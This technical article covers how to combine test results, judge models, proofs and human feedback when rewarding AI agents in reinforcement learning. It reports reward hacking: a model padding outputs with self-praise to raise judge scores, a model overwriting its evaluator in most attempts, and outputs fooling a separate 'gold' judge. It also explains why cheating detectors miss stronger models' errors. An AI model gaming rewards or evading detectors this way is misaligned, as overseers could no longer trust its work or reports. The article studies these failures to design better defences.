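OpenClaw-RL adds an episode's outcome to the average vote on each step. When the outcome is 0 or 1 and votes run from −1 to +1, the sum can reverse the order that the tests gave:

| Step | Outcome | Vote | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, in a failed episode | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Disapproved, in a successful episode | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Training then favours the step from the failed episode. This is sometimes right, because failed episodes can contain good steps. But if the judge's votes were wrong, the test results can't outweigh them.

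A smaller weight on the votes prevents the reversal. With a weight of w, a step scores at least 1 − w in a successful episode and at most w in a failed one, so w has to be below ½. At 0.3, steps in successful episodes score between 0.7 and 1.3, and steps in failed ones between −0.3 and 0.3. If the trainer codes a failure as −1 instead of 0, the limit on w rises to 1.

This limit applies when the trainer compares single steps. If it adds up the votes over a 40-step episode, 40w has to stay below ½, so w must be below 0.0125. More simply, the trainer can cap the votes' combined contribution at 0.4 in either direction, regardless of the episode's length, although votes beyond the cap then have no effect.

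Neither remedy works in a group where every attempt has the same outcome, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation then cancels the weight. If all eight attempts fail and the judge approves one step but disapproves of the seven it is compared with, the approved step gets an advantage of +2.65 at any weight. Dr. GRPO, which omits this division, would keep the advantage small.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) shows what can happen when the less reliable signal has most of the weight. The Qwen Team trained a model to predict what a terminal, a website or another environment would return to an agent. A judge model marked each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and the trainer multiplied the average by five. For some of the data, a program also checked the prediction and gave it 0 or 25. The team combined the judge's score and the program's at a ratio of nine to one. If that means a weighted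 average, passing the program's check adds 2.5 points, the same as a rise of about 0.56 in the judge's average mark.

The model learned to raise its scores by adding praise of its own output, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". To counter this, the team relied on the program's check, because praise can't change its result. They also told the judge to require exact matches where only one output is possible, and gave it only the predicted text. The program's check had only a tenth of the weight, so the other two measures probably did much to counter the praise.

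### Requiring both signals

Suppose the tests accept 90 per cent of right episodes and 25 per cent of wrong ones, so that their J is 0.65. A contradiction check accepts 90 per cent of right episodes and 50 per cent of wrong ones, for a J of 0.40. If the two make their errors independently and the trainer rewards only episodes that pass both, then:

- right episodes accepted = 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81
- wrong episodes accepted = 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125
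- J = 0.81 − 0.125 = 0.685

Requiring an episode to pass both signals is slightly better than using the tests alone, even though the second signal is much weaker. Accepting an episode that passes either one would be far worse, with a J of 0.365, because it would accept 99 per cent of right episodes but also 62.5 per cent of wrong ones.

The gain depends on which wrong episodes the check rejects. Suppose it accepts every wrong episode that passes the tests, and finds contradictions only in episodes that fail them anyway. If its errors on right episodes are still independent of the tests, J falls below that of the tests alone:

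| Rule | Right episodes accepted (%) | Wrong episodes accepted (%) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 90 | 25 | 0.65 |
| Both, with independent errors | 81 | 12.5 | 0.685 |
| Both, and the check accepts every wrong episode that passes the tests | 81 | 25 | 0.56 |
| Both, and the check rejects every wrong episode that passes the tests | 81 | 0 | 0.81 |

The check lowers the share of right episodes accepted by nine percentage points in every case. To make up for that, it has to reject at least 36 per cent of the wrong episodes that pass the tests (0.09 ÷ 0.25). A developer can measure that rejection rate directly on a sample of passing episodes, but can't infer it from the check's overall J, which is 0.40 in all three combinations.

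For a weak agent, the difference is larger than J suggests. If 200 of 2,000 episodes are right, the tests alone reward 180 right episodes and 450 wrong ones. Adding an independent check leaves 162 right and 225 wrong. In the worst case, the check removes 18 right episodes and no wrong ones.

A trainer can also require a pass and use the second signal only to grade what passed, as Xiaomi does when it multiplies test results by quality scores. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, apply this to corrections that people made to faulty programs. Their method, VARL, trains a second model, the discriminator, to tell human-written fixes from the agent's. The reward is:

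reward = test result (0 or 1) × probability, according to the discriminator, that a person wrote the fix

The formula needs no weight, because a failing fix always scores 0 and a passing one always scores higher. However, it gives a low score to a correct fix that no person would have written.

VARL raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy at fixing bugs from 50 to 65 per cent, and the model's edits were about as small as people's. Training on the tests alone gave similar accuracy, but the model rewrote whole programs despite instructions not to. Training on the discriminator alone kept the edits small but didn't improve accuracy.

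Damani and colleagues also tried a number puzzle with a deliberately faulty check. A model trained on the check alone learned to exploit the fault, whereas VARL raised true accuracy from 20 to 60 per cent with little exploitation. The second signal caught the wrong answers that the check accepted, presumably because they didn't look like human solutions.

### How independent the errors are

A developer who doubts one judge model may add several more and take a vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much this helps. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators, and calculated how strongly the judges' errors were correlated. The panel's worth in independent votes is then:

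effective votes = number of judges ÷ [1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation]

The average correlation between judges over 1,000 items was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.391 ≈ 2.6. The judges were worth 2.35 and 2.48 votes on two other sets of language questions, and 2.0 votes when choosing the better of two replies.

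The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0 per cent of the items, compared with about 94 per cent for a simulated panel whose members had the same error rates but erred independently. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous votes were right only 90.9 per cent of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on the first set of items and beat it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the real and simulated panels, even with access to the correct answers.

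Another study, which Gupta and Joshi cite, had more success with a method that models what the judges have in common. The method beat majority voting on most benchmarks, but nobody has tested either approach in reinforcement learning.

Kohli's items were short sentences on which people often disagree, so the figures may not carry over to agents' episodes. If they did, the pair of signals above would lose its advantage over the tests alone. With a correlation of 0.39 between the tests' errors and the check's errors on wrong episodes, both would accept the same 21 per cent of wrong episodes, and J would be 0.60. The pair is worse than the tests alone at any correlation above about 0.16, as long as the errors on right episodes stay independent.

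Tests, users and logs should have fewer errors in common than nine language models, because they draw on different evidence. They can still be wrong for the same reason, for example when the agent and the test writer both misread the date 03/04/2026.

### When a proof overrules the vote

A fixed order of authority avoids having to choose weights. In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) let a model's attempts propose an answer and a formal proof decide whether to reward it:

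1. The model answers a mathematics problem eight times. The most common answer becomes the candidate.
2. A system translates the problem and the candidate into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and searches for a proof.
3. If Lean accepts a proof, attempts with the candidate answer earn 1 and the others earn 0.
4. If the search finds no proof, the trainer withholds the reward from the candidate and compares the remaining answers with one another.

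The system has to examine only one answer per problem, which limits the cost. Step 4 keeps some training signal when the search fails. If α is the candidate's share of the attempts, the rewards are:

- attempt with the candidate answer: −0.01α + 0.01α²
- any other attempt: α × (its support − average support) + 0.01α²

An attempt's support is the share of the other non-candidate attempts that gave the same answer. Take the earlier example in which eight attempts gave five different answers. If the search finds no proof of 12, the result is:

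| Answer | Attempts | Reward | Advantage under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, the candidate | 3 | −0.002 | −0.06 |
| 9 | 2 | +0.058 | +1.59 |
| 14, 21 and 30 | 1 each | −0.036 | −0.99 |

Training now makes 9 more likely, although nothing has confirmed it. The candidate hardly changes.

With only two answers, a failed search for proof reverses the vote. In the example with nine Wednesdays and seven Fridays, Wednesday gets −0.88 and Friday +1.13, the same scores as grading against the true answer, Friday. If Wednesday had been right and the search had merely failed, the update would have been exactly wrong. If all the attempts agree and there is no proof, nothing changes.

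Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks, five of them in mathematics. In the third column, attempts without a proof earned nothing.

| Model | Majority vote | Proof or nothing | JURY-RL | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6 | 33.5 | 35.4 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.9 | 30.6 | 31.9 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4 | 43.2 | 43.9 | 43.9 |

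JURY-RL matched training on true answers to within 0.3 points, but the evidence for its fallback is weaker. When Chen and colleagues instead rewarded the majority answer whenever the proof search failed, the averages dropped to 28.3, 30.6 and 34.2. They conclude that rewarding an unproved majority speeds up collapse. But under their formula, this variant gives the majority answer a reward of 1 with or without a proof, which makes it the same as majority voting. The differences of up to 7.3 points between the two must therefore have another cause, such as variation between runs or implementation details. These differences are larger than JURY-RL's lead of 0.7 to 1.9 points over the third column.

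The proof system, whose verdict prevails in this method, is sometimes wrong. On the training problems, about 15 per cent of the answers it accepted were wrong, and it failed to confirm 12 per cent of the right ones. Training reinforces the error when the system accepts a wrong answer, just as it would under a plain vote, and favours the runner-up when the system fails to confirm a right one.

Lean checks proofs reliably, so the errors come mainly from the steps around the checking. Gupta and Joshi point out that a proof only establishes the formal statement, which may not match the problem. If the system translates 03/04/2026 as 4 March when the user meant 3 April, Lean can still correctly prove that the booking falls on a Wednesday.

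A less accurate signal may be more useful for weighting other evidence than for overruling it. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a tool checked the votes, and only 25 to 39 per cent of the answers it accepted were right. Weighting the votes by the tool's results still beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using those results to exclude votes did harm.

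### When the return overrules the person

Robotics has a counterpart in which the outcome decides whether to believe a person. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, start from the observation that feedback tends to be wrong in particular situations. Someone who doesn't know how far a robot's arm can bend may praise movements that it can't complete, for example, and be right about everything else. Their method, REPaIR, looks at the return, which is the total reward over an episode. For each action in each situation, it records the highest return of any episode that included it, and calculates:

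- trust in "good" = (best return with this action − lowest recorded) ÷ (highest recorded − lowest recorded)
- trust in "bad" = 1 − trust in "good"

REPaIR keeps feedback with high trust, ignores feedback with middling trust and reverses feedback with very low trust. In one set of experiments, the thresholds were 0.35 and 0.05. Suppose the recorded returns run from −56 to 94, a range of 150, and a person calls three actions bad. The best episode with the first action returned −11, which is 45 above the minimum, so trust in the objection is 1 − 45 ÷ 150 = 0.7 and REPaIR keeps it. The best episode with the second action returned 64, so trust is 0.2 and REPaIR ignores the objection. The best episode with the third action returned 94, so trust is 0 and REPaIR changes the objection to approval.

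In simulation, an agent learned to put four objects in one bin and two in another, while a critic gave correct feedback in a set share of situations. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues added REPaIR to existing methods and compared the results with those of the same methods without REPaIR, at ten fixed levels of trust in the critic. Policy Shaping is Griffith and colleagues' method, and TAMER-P follows predicted human feedback with a probability that declines over time. The table shows at how many of the ten levels REPaIR did significantly better, about the same or significantly worse.

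| Situations with correct feedback (%) | Policy Shaping: better / same / worse | TAMER-P: better / same / worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 / 1 / 4 | 7 / 1 / 2 |
| 20 | 6 / 4 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 2 |
| 40 | 10 / 0 / 0 | 8 / 2 / 0 |
| 60 | 5 / 2 / 3 | 0 / 6 / 4 |
| 80 | 5 / 3 / 2 | 0 / 6 / 4 |
| 100 | 6 / 1 / 3 | 3 / 2 / 5 |

REPaIR is useful mainly when the trainer doesn't know how good the feedback is, because the best results came from a fixed level of trust that matched the feedback's true quality. With Policy Shaping, REPaIR beat an agent that ignored feedback only when at least 60 per cent of situations had correct feedback. In a test where a real robot learned to grasp a cup, using feedback from a camera that its arm sometimes blocked, REPaIR scored 1,788 and the better of two fixed trust levels scored 1,680. With five runs each, the difference was not statistically significant.

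The method assumes that the return is correct. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues state this, and cite earlier work showing that an agent with a faulty reward and no other information can't recover. This assumption fails in the booking episode. The tests pass, so the return is as high as it can be, and REPaIR would turn the correction "You changed the wrong function" into praise for the edit, reversing the only signal that had exposed the fault in the tests.

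A correct return can also mislead when it is only a pass or a fail. Suppose the user objects to a mistaken edit, the agent fixes it and the final program is right. The edit now belongs to a successful episode, so REPaIR would reverse the objection that led to the success. In the bin task, each extra move lowered the return, so mistakes reduced it even when the agent recovered. A trainer using this rule for coding agents would have to penalize detours in a similar way, or judge the objection by the state of the program when the user objected. REPaIR also needs repeated examples of the same action in the same situation, which are rare in a repository.

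### A different authority for each question

Both methods use one signal to settle every question. In an agent's episode, the signals often disagree because they bear on different questions, and a trainer can rely on each signal for the questions it is best suited to settle. The trainer can use the log to determine whether the skipped module ran, use the tests to determine whether the program gives the right result on the dates they cover, and defer to the user on whether the request allowed a change to shared code.

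This leaves little conflict in the booking episode. Two signals still conflict when they give different answers to the same question, as when the user writes "It still shows 4 March" and a test shows 3 April. The trainer then needs new evidence, for example from reopening the form, and can leave the episode out of training until it has some. Leaving episodes out also has drawbacks, as it did with Composer's broken tool calls.

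### Training on a detector or keeping it for audits

A detector is a program or model that checks for signs that an agent has cheated or made a mistake. Contradiction checks are one kind. Developers disagree about whether to include a detector's verdict in the reward. Supporters argue that a trainer who finds cheating and rewards it anyway is teaching the agent to cheat. Opponents argue that including the verdict teaches the agent to satisfy the detector, which it can do either by behaving better or by misbehaving in ways the detector misses. The trainer can't tell which has happened from the detector's results alone, so opponents would use the detector only to audit the agent.

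Detectors can lose accuracy even when nobody trains against them. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions. On mathematics problems that every model had got wrong at least once, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 per cent of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 per cent of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. If it accepted 95 per cent of right answers from both, its J would be 0.63 for Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 0.12 for Qwen3-32B's.

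The checkers noticed weaker models' surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, but stronger models tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it, which left fewer contradictions to detect. GPT-4o, a larger checker, did only slightly better than a seven-billion-parameter model on strong models' answers.

Zhou and colleagues compared different models and didn't train any, so they haven't shown that the same decline occurs during one agent's training, though this is plausible. If it does, an auditor could misread the resulting drop in alarms as progress. Suppose an agent cheats in 60 of 3,000 episodes both before and after training, while the detector's success rate falls from 68 to 17 per cent. True alarms would fall from about 41 to 10. A developer can guard against this by having people examine some of the episodes that raised no alarm.

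Some direct tests support training on a detector. Gupta and Joshi describe how researchers curbed the model that had overwritten its evaluator in 99.9 per cent of attempts. The researchers found a pattern in its internal activations that accompanied shortcuts, and during training they reduced the advantage of attempts that showed it. Cheating fell to 24.9 per cent of attempts, and the share of problems solved rose from 1.2 to 12.0 per cent. Suppressing the same pattern only while the model wrote its answers left cheating at 72.3 per cent. VARL's discriminator also acts as a detector of unnatural solutions, and Damani and colleagues keep retraining it as the agent changes, so the agent never faces a fixed target.

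Audits have support too. In another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, an auditing agent with no access to the training judge flagged all six runs in which a model had learned to exploit that judge. Six detections don't establish how often it would raise false alarms. Keeping the auditor separate from the training judge is also not enough on its own. When researchers trained a model against judges that reason before they decide, its outputs also fooled the "gold" judge used as the standard. This is unsurprising given Kohli's correlations, because a second language model is likely to share the first one's weaknesses.

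Detection of cheating by coding agents is still poor, however it is used. When a language model looked for planted cheating, comparing ten attempts at once raised its score only from 0.45 to 0.63, where 1 is perfect. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable errors inside reinforcement learning, and each covered only one task or a few models.

On this evidence, whether a detector is safe to train on depends largely on what the agent has to do to satisfy it. If a program compares a report in a required format with a log that the agent can't alter, the agent can avoid the penalty only by reporting accurately. A judge that reads the agent's account is easier to fool, because the agent can change the account without changing the work. A developer could therefore put the log comparison in the reward and reserve the judge for audits, in which people would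 also read a sample of episodes.
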